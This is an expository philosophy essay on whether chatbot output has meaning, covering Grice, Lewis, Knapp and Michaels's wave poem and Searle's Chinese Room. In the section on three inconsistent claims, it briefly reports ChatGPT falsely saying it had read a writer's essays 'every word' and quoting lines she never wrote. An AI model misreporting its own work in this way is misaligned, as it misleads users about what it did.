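# Whether machines that produce words have intentional content

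## What is being asked when a machine prints a sentence

A user types "What is the capital of Spain?" and Anthropic's chatbot Claude prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Most users would call this a true English sentence, but many philosophers and linguists are less sure. On a long-standing view, words mean what they do because the people who utter them intend something by them. If a chatbot intends nothing, its output only resembles language, as a cloud can resemble a camel. Other philosophers think chatbot output is ordinary language with its ordinary meaning, though they disagree about why. The dispute matters outside philosophy because anyone who calls a chatbot's answer false or misleading assumes that it means something.

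Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, work through this example, which they take from the philosophers Cappelen and Dever. It raises at least four questions, and authors often run them together:

1. Are the marks on the screen English words, or do they only have the shape of English words?
2. If they are words, do they have their standing meaning, the meaning those words have in English across their occasions of use?
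3. Does the whole string express a definite proposition on this occasion, that is, a claim that is true or false?
4. Does the machine itself mean anything by the string, or understand it?

Stone and Stojnić set aside what the machine itself means and argue only about what its words mean in the language. They can do so because the two questions can have different answers, as two cases in Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* show. Suppose dust settles on a countertop in the shape of "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "The dog barks". Swahili grammar played no part in how the dust fell, and Green concludes that there are no words on the countertop. Now suppose that Green utters the sentence without knowing what it means, but knowing which part is the noun and which the verb. He has still produced Swahili words with their usual meaning, and may even have said something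 true.

### Types, tokens and the word "racket"

"Word" is itself ambiguous. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, imagines a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" In one sense the note has two words, and in another it has four. The two are word types, "remember" and "homework" as such. The four are word tokens, particular inscriptions at particular places on the paper. (Engineers use "token" for the pieces of text that a language model processes; "text unit" is a safer name for those.)

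Spelling does not determine which type a token belongs to. English has two words spelled "racket". One names the thing tennis players hold and comes from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, by way of French and Latin names for games. The other names a loud noise and began in Middle English as an imitation of sound. They are homonyms, different words with the same spelling or sound. Stone and Stojnić give the example "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", where a reader cannot tell from the letters which word the sentence contains.

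Suppose a chatbot prints that sentence. If it has produced an English word, it has presumably produced one of the two, and something must determine which. The standing meaning and the claim about the closet both depend on which word it is. Whether the machine has sports equipment in mind, or noise, or nothing at all, is a separate question.

A sentence may not express a definite proposition even if its words are the right ones and have the right standing meanings. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) describe a babysitter who says "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall. Her remark is true if she is comparing him with other boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general. The standing meaning of "tall" doesn't determine which comparison she is making. The Madrid sentence has few gaps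 of this sort, so it is an easy case and perhaps a misleading example.

### Content, intentions and reference

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something. *Intentionality* (Speaks 2007) gives examples of things with this property, including a name, a belief about the weather in South Bend, the lines on a map and the needle of a fuel gauge. The intentional content of such a thing is what it represents. The term can mislead newcomers, because an intention in the ordinary sense of a plan or aim is just one kind of mental state that has content. Beliefs and hopes have it too. Saying that a machine has no intentions is therefore different from saying that nothing in the machine or its output is about anything, and it takes an argument to get from one claim to the other.

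Most arguments about chatbots concern communicative intentions. A communicative intention is an intention to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that very intention. Someone who bangs on the wall to tell the neighbours to be quiet wants them to stop making noise, and wants them to stop because they recognise that this is what she wants.

Fuel gauges and books can be about things even though they have no minds. The usual explanation, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998) sets out, is that the sentences in a book have derived intentionality, meaning they have content only because a writer and readers interpret them. The thoughts of the writer and readers have original intentionality, which does not depend on any interpreter. A chatbot's output could therefore have content because the machine has original intentionality, or because the output derives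 its content from somebody's mind, though it is hard to say whose. The designers of a railway sign that generates service announcements work out in advance what each pattern of words will report, but nobody at Anthropic worked out which fact a given string should report. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the meaning of chatbot text cannot come transparently from its designers' intentions.

Standing meaning also differs from speaker meaning, which is what a speaker means by an utterance. Green's neighbour points to a wolfhound and says "That deerhound is beautiful." She means the wolfhound, but "deerhound" stands for dogs of another breed. The same distinction applies to reference, the relation between an expression and the thing it stands for, because the neighbour refers to a dog that her word does not refer to. Meaning also involves more than reference. In the stock example, given in the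 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of exactly the same creatures but differ in meaning.

Some of the disagreement in this literature is only about usage. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) ask whether the word "Peano" in a model's output refers to the mathematician Peano, and do not directly address whether the model itself refers to him. They use "word" for any string of symbols, meaningful or not, so for them it is trivial that language models produce words. The philosopher David Kaplan holds that the speaker's intention fixes which word a token is an instance of, so on his view this claim is not trivial.

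### How a language model produces text

Given any stretch of text, a large language model computes how likely each possible next piece is. It first cuts the text into units. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4 cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". A common method forms these units by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging sequences that occur often, so the cuts may not fall between the meaningful parts of a word. Each unit has an identifying number and an input vector, a fixed list of numbers with which the calculation begins. The input vector doesn't depend on context, so "racket" starts from the same one whether it means a loud noise or a tennis racket.

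Hattiangadi and Schoubye make this point about "bat", and take it as one reason to doubt that anything inside a model settles which of two homonyms it has produced. But in the layers after the input, the attention mechanism updates the vector at each position with information from other positions, using weights that the program computes for each text. The result is a contextual embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text unit in its surroundings. The embedding for "racket" after "tennis" and "serve" differs from the one after "din" and "banging", and Stone and Stojnić cite strong evidence that models separate fine-grained word senses in this way.

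Some of the doubt remains, because any difference between the word's embeddings comes entirely from the text. If two passages are identical up to and including "racket", the model computes identical embeddings for that word in both. For "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", with no earlier text, the embedding may be closer to the noise sense or the sports sense, but it is the same every time.

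The program uses the last of these vectors to compute a score for every text unit in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It draws one unit at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A setting called "temperature" controls how much chance affects the draw. In the usual formula, the probability of a unit with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If one candidate scores one point higher than another, it is about 2.7 times as likely at *T* = 1, about 7.4 times at *T* = 0.5, and about 1.6 times at *T* = 2. Hattiangadi and Schoubye emphasize this randomness. A person who hesitates between two phrasings is usually choosing between ways to say the same thing, whereas a random draw can produce a different claim, even one that contradicts the model's answer to the same question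 a minute earlier.

The scores depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Developers start with random parameters and have the model predict the next unit of text in passages from books, websites and articles. After each prediction, they adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After billions of steps, the model can continue text fluently, but it has no built-in tendency towards truth or usefulness. To make a chatbot, developers therefore have people rank alternative answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They train a second program, the reward model, to score answers as those people would, then train the chatbot further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

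One cannot infer that a program is unable to mean or understand anything from the fact that it "merely predicts the next word". Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it still produces harmony. Their warning concerns cognitive capacities, so it bears most directly on whether the machine understands. But someone who denies that the machine's marks are words also needs more than a description of the machinery. They need to explain what producing a word requires and why this machinery doesn't meet those requirements.

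### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić reduce the dispute to three claims:

1. Chatbot output is meaningful.
2. Chatbot output is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

Any two of these rule out the other, and each has something going for it.

The view that the output is meaningful is close to common sense. The journalist Ezra Klein gave GPT-5 his children's details, got back the names of almost a dozen real camps, and enrolled his children in one. People who complain about chatbots assume meaning as much as people who praise them do, since calling an output false treats it as a claim. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was actually reading her essays, it printed that it was, "every word", and then quoted lines she had never written.

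The "racket" sentence supports the demand for intentions, because a reader who wants to know what was in the closet will naturally ask what the writer had in mind. Grice, Kripke and Kaplan also gave speakers' intentions a central place in their influential theories of language.

Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots lack such intentions because of how the reward model works. It scores texts, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts that convey any particular proposition. Its scores also reflect what raters tended to like, which is different from an aim to change what a particular user believes, and even more different from an aim to do so by getting the user to recognise that aim. Newer chatbots also draw on retrieved documents and intermediate reasoning steps, but Stone and Stojnić think these constrain the same kind of choice and do not supply the missing intentions.

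Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, named this tension the Problem of Bot Speech: nearly every major theory of what gives words their meaning implies that bots' output is literally meaningless, yet it may sometimes be better to trust a bot than a human.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that chatbot output is meaningful. They argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them. They accept that people can still acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the output. Emily Bender and her colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, hold a similar view.

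Cappelen and Dever reject the claim that chatbots lack communicative intentions. They hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that asserts, asks, believes and wants. Stone and Stojnić object that this view doesn't explain what a communicative intention could be if ChatGPT has one.

Stone and Stojnić deny that meaningful output needs communicative intentions, whether it comes from humans or machines, and appeal instead to mechanism and social convention. Green agrees. So does Grindrod (2024), who suggests in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that communicative intentions may be one route to meaning, but not one that language models take. Mandelkern and Linzen are harder to place. They deny that a speaker needs substantive true beliefs about a thing to refer to it, but they find a weaker requirement of intention more plausible, and they do not claim to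 have a decisive argument that models' words refer.

Green accuses Bender and her colleagues of a fallacy. They observe that no communicative intent lies behind a model's text and infer that the text has no linguistic meaning. The inference needs a further premise, that meaningful output requires communicative intentions. Bender and her colleagues only hint at this premise, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend it at length. It is first a claim about human language and only then about machines, and the case for it goes back to an article Paul Grice published in 1957.

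## Meaning explained by intentions, 1957 to 1982

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) begins by distinguishing two uses of the verb "mean". In "Those spots mean measles", the spots are evidence of the disease, and the speaker can't consistently add "but he hasn't got measles". Someone who says "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" can consistently add that the bus isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the first use natural meaning and the second nonnatural meaning. Words have nonnatural meaning, and he wanted to explain what it is.

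Grice first rejected a causal account of meaning, on which a sign means whatever belief it tends to produce in people who have learned to respond to it. People who see a man put on a tail coat conclude that he is going to a dance. They learned to make this inference, but putting on the coat still doesn't mean "I am going to a dance" in the way that a sentence does. If Grice is right, regularly producing beliefs in readers isn't enough to make a chatbot's output meaningful.

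### Grice's conditions

Grice built up his own answer in steps, adding a condition whenever a case showed that the earlier ones were too weak.

1. The speaker intends to produce a belief in an audience. This isn't enough, because someone might leave B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder to make a detective suspect B. The handkerchief doesn't mean that B is the murderer.
2. The speaker also intends the audience to recognise that intention. This excludes the handkerchief, but not Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. He wants her to believe that John is dead, and wants her to see that he wants this. But he hasn't told her that John is dead, since she only has to look.
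3. The speaker intends this recognition to help produce the belief. Grice compared showing Mr. X a photograph of his wife with another man and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would arouse Mr. X's suspicions even if he came across it by accident. The drawing will do so only if he thinks that someone drew it to inform him, and wasn't just doodling.

Suppose Anne tells Ben, "I know where the keys are" (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*). She intends him to believe that she knows, to notice that she is trying to get him to believe it, and to believe it partly because he notices. Ben can't inspect her memory, but he can see that she is trying to inform him, and he assumes she wouldn't do that if she had no idea where the keys were. If she had been reading the sentence aloud from a novel, Ben would have heard the same words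 but would not have had that reason to believe her.

Grice required the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention to be a reason for its response, not merely a cause. If someone blushed automatically whenever he recognised that a certain grunt was meant to make him blush, the grunt still wouldn't mean anything. Grice also allowed for intended effects other than belief. A policeman means something by waving a car down, but not by standing in the road to stop it.

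Grice proposed that, roughly, an utterance meant something if somebody meant something by it. He saw that traffic lights don't quite fit this account. A change to red means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be odd to say that anybody, even the city authorities, meant this by that particular change. He still thought the light's meaning involved somebody's intentions in some way. As with the railway sign, officials decided in advance what the signal would be used to tell people.

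### From speaker meaning to standing meaning

Grice thought that what speakers mean on particular occasions is more basic than what expressions mean in general, though he acknowledged that this was controversial. As a "first shot", he suggested that an expression's general meaning consists in what people intend to bring about by using it. On this proposal, "It's raining" has its meaning because English speakers use it to get listeners to believe, in the way just described, that it is raining.

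This proposal leaves more room for chatbot output to have meaning than the analysis of speaker meaning does. Under that analysis, a chatbot without intentions can't mean anything by "It's raining". But if the sentence's standing meaning depends on what people generally intend by it, the sentence doesn't obviously lose that meaning when it is produced once without an intention. To conclude that the output lacks even standing meaning, one also has to show that it isn't an occurrence of the English sentence.

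Anne can expect Ben to recognise her intention only because both of them already know how people use the words, and Grice's proposal also leaves this shared knowledge unexplained. The philosopher David Lewis explained it in *Convention* (1969). In one of his examples, a telephone call gets cut off. One person should ring back and the other should wait, but it doesn't matter who does which. If everyone in a town expects the original caller to ring back, each person has a reason to follow that practice, so it sustains itself. Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that people conform to, expect others to conform to, and prefer to conform to provided that others do. All of this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if people had settled on it instead.

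In *Languages and Language* (1975), Lewis applied this to whole languages. He treated a language as an abstract assignment of meanings to sentences. There are endlessly many such assignments, including one on which "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means that snow is white. A population uses a particular language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. Under such a convention, people try not to utter sentences of the language unless they are true in it, and they expect the same of others, so they tend to believe what others say. Grice took for granted that speakers can count on listeners to recognise their intentions, and Lewis's account explains why they can.

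Both accounts require minds on each side of an exchange. Grice's speaker intends the listener to think something, and the listener has to recognise that intention and treat it as a reason for thinking it. Lewis's speakers try to avoid falsehood, and his listeners form expectations about them. A chatbot's user can do the listener's part, but a program without beliefs or aims can't do the speaker's. However, Lewis's convention belongs to a population, so someone who accepts his account can agree that English has its meanings only because people have minds, and still ask whether every occurrence of an English sentence has to come from one of those people.

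### Do ordinary speakers have such intentions?

Some critics think that Grice's conditions are too demanding even for human beings. Devitt, in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, points out that people often speak or write without trying to communicate, as when they muse aloud or try out a line of a poem. He finds it implausible that everyone who uses words meaningfully has an audience in mind, even if a person making notes could be said to address her future self. A later, more complicated version of Grice's conditions has five clauses. The last requires the speaker to intend the audience to think that the speaker intended the audience's response to rest partly on recognising the first intention. Devitt doubts that any speaker's mind contains such a structure.

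Grice's account seems to demand too much of young children. A toddler who asks for juice would have to intend her father to recognise what she intends him to do, which means having a thought about his thoughts about her. Devitt makes a similar argument against a different view, that a speaker refers to something by intending to refer to it. Such an intention requires the concept of reference, but three-year-olds refer to things, and the evidence he cites suggests that children begin to think about language only in middle childhood.

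The usual reply is that these intentions can be tacit. Grice denied filling conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences" and said that explicit plans to convey something are probably rare. We normally take speakers to intend what their words usually convey, and we use the context to settle doubtful cases. A man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump, even if he never explicitly planned to ask for the other kind. Lewis likewise held that people can act with definite intentions without deliberating, and that the knowledge behind a convention may be merely potential, meaning that anyone who thought hard enough could have it.

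Devitt objects that if the complicated states aren't really there, Grice has not explained speaker meaning. One could answer that tacit intentions show up in what people are disposed to do. If Ben thinks Anne is talking about a different set of keys, she corrects him, even though she never said to herself that she intended him to think of these ones. This makes the theory more plausible for people but makes it harder to exclude machines, because a chatbot will rephrase its answer when a user misunderstands it. An intentionalist therefore needs a notion of tacit intention weak enough to include toddlers but strong enough to exclude chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's 2025 definition of implicit attitudes is one attempt to supply it. Devitt's alternative wouldn't automatically imply that machines mean anything. He thinks a speaker means something by expressing a thought, with or without an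 audience, so a machine would still need something like a thought to express.

### The ant and the wave

The philosopher Hilary Putnam opened *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam expected most people to agree, on reflection, that the ant has not depicted Churchill. It has never seen him or a picture of him, and it didn't intend to depict anyone. Putnam said the same of a trail that spelled Churchill's name by chance. Resemblance can't be what makes a mark represent something, since the trail looks like Churchill without representing him, and his printed name represents him even though it looks nothing like him.

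The ant's trail lacks more than an intention. Putnam pointed out that to intend a line to stand for Churchill, one must already be able to think about Churchill, and this ability needs explaining too. His own explanation relied heavily on causal contact with the things thought about, which the ant has not had with Churchill.

A year later, the literary critics Knapp and Michaels (1982) took a similar case much further in *Against Theory*. They imagined a walker who finds marks on a beach that spell out the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal". She can read it, and may think she understands it without thinking about an author. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza below the first. She now has to explain the marks, perhaps by supposing that the sea is alive, that Wordsworth's ghost is at work, or that erosion produced them by accident. Knapp and Michaels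 held that if she settles on accident, she will stop regarding the marks as words and regard them as shapes that happen to resemble words.

"Against Theory" argues that a walker who finds a stanza in the sand assumes it has an author, but doesn't notice the assumption because she doesn't know who the author is. If she gives it up after seeing a wave leave more of the poem, she is left with no language at all, rather than with a poem whose meaning lacks an author. In a further example, scientists surface in a submarine and cheer because their experiment has worked. On this view, the marks would become writing again, though their shapes had not changed.

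In "Against Theory", Knapp and Michaels argued that a text's meaning "is simply identical to the author's intended meaning", so there is nothing for a theory to connect. According to a summary from *Critical Inquiry*, which published the essay, its targets were both E. D. Hirsch, an "objectivist" about interpretation, and Paul de Man, who emphasised indeterminacy. Knapp and Michaels thought that both sides wrongly separated meaning from intention. They mentioned computers only briefly, writing that the real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions and that their beach example can't settle it.

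### What the critics replied

University of Chicago Press' *Against Theory* (1985) collects the essay and the replies to it. Much of the exchange was about whether literary theory had any point. In *Truth or Consequences* (1983), Mailloux argued that theory does affect what critics do. Hershel Parker, who studied how authors revise, challenged the essay more directly, arguing that real books contain meanings nobody intended. On his account, Mark Twain wrote parts of *Pudd'nhead Wilson* before deciding that a character was born a slave, and left some of those passages in. Readers now find a racial significance in them that Twain didn't have in mind when he wrote them. Parker's cases are good evidence that readers find more in a text than its author put there, but they don't show that words can exist without an author, since Twain wrote every sentence.

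The philosopher John Searle made the more damaging objection in *Literary Theory and Its Discontents* (1994). He argued that Knapp and Michaels had confused what a speaker means with what a sentence means. Nobody means anything by the stanza on the beach, but its sentences mean the same in English as they do in a book. This distinction explains the walker's change of mind at least as well as their account does. Once she knows about the erosion, she can no longer sensibly ask why the poet chose the word "slumber", but she can still say that the stanza rhymes and that its second line is about fear.

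Knapp and Michaels can reply that Searle assumes the marks are English sentences. The same shapes could belong to a code or to another language, and nothing in the sand determines which. This extends the problem of the two words spelled "racket" to whole languages. In a later essay, Knapp and Michaels argued more generally that no plausible criterion of textual identity is independent of the author's intention. Their response is effective against the view that shape alone makes a mark a word, but it doesn't show that the only alternative is an intention.

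### The wave poem after chatbots

Timothy Bewes notes in *What if?* that Michaels has kept returning to the wave poem, and language models gave others a reason to do so. Siraganian, in *Against Theory, now with bots!*, used it to discuss a legal dispute. Ronald Collins and David Skover had drawn on theories of reading to argue that the American constitution's protection of free speech extends to computer output, whether or not anyone intends it. Siraganian replied that the idea of speech without intention rests on a misunderstanding of both speech and language.

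In June 2023, *Critical Inquiry* ran an online forum, *Again Theory*, edited by Matthew Kirschenbaum. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, summarises Knapp and Michaels's position there as being that texts from ChatGPT are not really texts, and that anyone who thinks they mean something is deluded. Katz finds this framework too narrow. He gives the example of a student who imitates academic prose to get a good grade. Her essay may contain an argument that her teacher can identify but that she would not recognise as her own. If meaning is whatever the author intended, it is unclear whose meaning the teacher has found.

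In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, written for the forum, the literary scholar Underwood (2023) compared Knapp and Michaels with the "stochastic parrots" paper by Bender and her colleagues. Bender and her colleagues treat intention as a grounding that words need to have meaning, so they think a chatbot produces linguistic form without meaning. Knapp and Michaels deny that words can exist without meaning, so in their view a chatbot doesn't produce language at all.

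Underwood thinks the success of language models supports theories on which meaning is a collective phenomenon, because the models imitate large bodies of writing instead of individual minds. Their success shows that patterns in writing are enough to generate fluent text, but fluency doesn't establish whether the text means anything, since the stanza on the beach is as fluent as Wordsworth's. Underwood also notes that models became more useful when developers trained them to distinguish their own words from those of the person they were answering, which complicates any attempt to dispense with authors.

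Bajohr's *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts* suggests that the walker may assume an author out of a habit formed when only humans produced fluent prose. Readers have always expected an unknown text to come from a human being, and Bajohr argues that this expectation will weaken as machine-written text spreads. If so, the walker's assumption would be poor evidence about what words are.

### How far a language model resembles a wave

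The waves have no connection with English. If English speakers had come to call Madrid "Lisbon", the same erosion would have left the same marks, but a model trained on their writing would have printed "Lisbon is the capital of Spain". The model's output depends on how people use English, which is why it consists of English sentences instead of random letters.

The ant and the wave both lack relevant intentions and any relevant causal connection with Churchill or with English, so we can't tell from either case which absence explains our verdict. The same is true of Green's Swahili dust, though he explains the verdict without mentioning intentions. To support intentionalism, we need a case where the connection with the language is present but the intention is missing, and we still want to say that there are no words.

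Suppose someone tips a cut-up newspaper out of a bag, and three pieces happen to land in a row that reads "mayor bites dog". The slips carry English words because people at the newspaper put them there, but it is much less clear that the row claims that a mayor bit a dog. So a causal connection with English may be enough for the slips to carry words but not for the row to make a claim. A language model has a closer connection with English than the bag does, because the order of its words depends on how English speakers combine them.

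One can accept this difference and still think that the model's output is unlike human language. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, argues that the way language models calculate meaning has a fundamentally different place in the world, even where the results look alike. Knapp and Michaels could say that training is just a complicated form of erosion. But erosion seemed unable to produce words partly because it had nothing to do with English. They would need a separate argument that a process shaped by English at every step still can't produce an English word.

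## Searle's Chinese Room, 1980

By the late 1970s some computer scientists claimed that their programs already understood English. Searle (1980) replied in *Minds, brains, and programs* with a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese without understanding a word of it. Searle was asking whether a machine could understand language just because it runs the right program, whereas Grice had asked what people must intend in order to mean something.

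Searle's example was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the program he had in mind was their Script Applier Mechanism, or SAM, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Any reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer that he didn't, although this isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give answers like this because they contained "scripts", stored descriptions of what usually happens in places such as restaurants.

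Searle argued against "strong AI", which claims that a suitably programmed computer literally understands a story and that its program explains how people understand it. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for testing theories about the mind. He added that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs.

### The man in the room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and isn't even confident that he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and a third, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes, which is all Searle means by calling them "formal". Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the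 third questions, and the symbols he hands back "answers to the questions".

They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the usual way. Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers are as good as his English ones. Nobody outside can tell that he speaks no Chinese. He knows that the story is about a hamburger when he answers in English, but in Chinese he knows only which shapes to write after which.

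Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand Chinese merely because it runs such a program, since he could do everything the computer does and still understand no Chinese. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, as he understood German less well than French, but he thought the computer had no understanding at all.

The idea of a person carrying out a program without knowing what it is for was already familiar when Searle wrote. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a chess program that someone could follow on paper without knowing how to play. In a 1961 Soviet short story, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In Searle's version, the same person works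 both with and without understanding, so he can compare the two from his own experience.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the story treats a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as unintelligible. The argument would work equally well with any other language. When Searle retold the story in *Scientific American* (1990), he invited readers to pick one they didn't understand.

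### The argument in three premises

In 1984 Searle gave the argument a more general form:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantic content nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

The first premise is that we can specify a program by saying which symbols the machine should write when it encounters which others, without saying what any of them stand for. The second is that a belief's content makes it the belief it is. People can express the content of the belief that it is raining, for example, in sentences of many different shapes.

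In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle said it "follows immediately" from these two points that a program by itself can't constitute a mind. But they show only that a program and a mind are different things, like a recipe and a cake. To show that running a program can't produce a mind, Searle needs the third premise, and the Chinese Room is his evidence for it.

David Chalmers parodied the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to confuse a written recipe with what happens when someone follows it. Searle has a partial answer, because a recipe specifies its ingredients and a program doesn't. A computer can be built out of toilet paper and small stones, so whatever special powers a brain has, running a program doesn't guarantee having them. However, this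 assumes that understanding requires such powers, so the answer still depends on the Chinese room thought experiment.

### Could something other than the man understand?

The journal printed Searle's article with 27 commentaries, and he had already heard several objections while giving talks. The most common was the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say that the whole system does, and that he is only one part of it, along with the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. As Paul and Patricia Churchland put it, "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does." If the systems reply is right, the man's ignorance doesn't show that nothing in the room understands Chinese, so Searle's case doesn't support his third premise.

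Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, since every part of it is inside him.

The man's failure to understand Chinese shows that no part of him understands it only if we assume that a part of a person can't do what the person can't. Jack Copeland questioned that assumption by pointing out that parts of our brains may solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve one if asked. Searle considered the suggestion that the man would contain one subsystem that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He objected that the two would be nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers"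 refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows when he follows the rules, and the dispute is about whether the Chinese subsystem knows more than that.

Searle also asked what reason, apart from its good answers, anyone has to believe that the system understands. He argued that if input, output and a program in between were enough, his stomach would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. In the 1990s he went further and claimed that one could interpret the molecules in a wall as running the word processor WordStar. Chalmers and Ned Block replied that a computer, unlike a wall, would have gone into the different states its program specifies if its input had been different. This is a good reason to deny that walls and stomachs run a Chinese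 program, but it doesn't show that a system that does run one understands Chinese.

According to the virtual mind reply, which Marvin Minsky and others suggested in 1980, the running program creates a new agent, distinct from both the man and the system, and this agent understands. David Cole later defended this view by considering how the room would answer personal questions. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't be about Searle or draw on his memories and opinions. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, reporting different memories and denying that it knew any Chinese. Cole concluded that neither personality could be identical with the system that produced both.

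This reply denies that whatever runs the program must be the thing that understands. If that is right, it doesn't matter that the man says he understands no Chinese, even after he has memorised the rules. Tim Maudlin thought that Searle never adequately answered this reply. The closest Searle comes to an answer in the 1980 article is his rejection of the two subsystems. The physicist Roger Penrose found it implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's consciousness. Cole's cases seem to show that if anyone understands the Chinese questions, it isn't Searle, but they don't show that anyone does, since a character in a novel can also differ from the author without being real.

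### Adding a body or copying a brain

Defenders of the robot reply accept the third premise, that shuffling symbols isn't enough. They propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would have the right connections with things in the world. The reply is compatible with Searle's conclusion, which is only about programs "by themselves", but it would allow a computer to understand Chinese.

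Searle answered that the robot's camera would just provide more symbols. Suppose that some of the slips the man receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs. The man doesn't know this, and he understands the symbols no better than before. Searle also noted that anyone who makes the robot reply tacitly concedes that cognition involves more than manipulating symbols.

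Jerry Fodor conceded this but accused Searle of a fallacy. A man who sits in the robot's head and passes symbols along may be the wrong kind of causal link between its symbols and the world, but it doesn't follow that every causal link is the wrong kind. The disagreement partly depends on whether something has to be aware of a connection for that connection to give its symbols content. On theories like Putnam's, which emphasise causal contact with the things thought about, the man's ignorance of the camera isn't decisive. Searle rejected these theories and continued to tie meaning to consciousness. Stevan Harnad turned the difficulty into the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

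The brain simulator reply is a more direct attack on the third premise. It involves a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. According to the reply, if she understands the story, the machine running the program should too.

Searle imagined the man operating a large set of water pipes, arranged like the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, with instructions about which valves to open so that Chinese answers come out at the other end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the formal pattern of the neurons' firings and lack the brain's power to produce mental states. He didn't think this power had to be unique to brains, and he allowed that Martians might think with a different chemistry. He also considered brains to be machines, so in his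 view some machines can think. But he saw no reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything, since a simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched.

The case of the pipes is weaker than the original. In the room, Searle could appeal to what he himself would and wouldn't understand, but here he mostly relies on our feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. Zenon Pylyshyn challenged this by imagining someone whose neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. She would go on speaking exactly as before, but on Searle's view she would at some point stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to say when that would happen or what she would notice.

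The comparison with rain doesn't settle the matter either. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated adding machine still gives the right sum. The two sides disagree about which of these cases understanding resembles.

### Behaviour and intuition

We judge from other people's behaviour whether they understand Chinese. Defenders of the other minds reply say that if a computer behaves the same way, we should make the same judgement about it. They challenge Searle's confidence that he has described a case of perfect answers without understanding, rather than directly challenging any of the three premises.

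Searle answered that the problem is what he attributes to other people when he says that they understand, not how he knows that they do. This is a fair point, since evidence of understanding is different from understanding itself. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, as long as we didn't know how it worked. He thought we should stop doing so on learning that it ran a formal program, because formal programs aren't sufficient for understanding. But the room was meant to establish that claim, so he can't use our change of view as further evidence for it.

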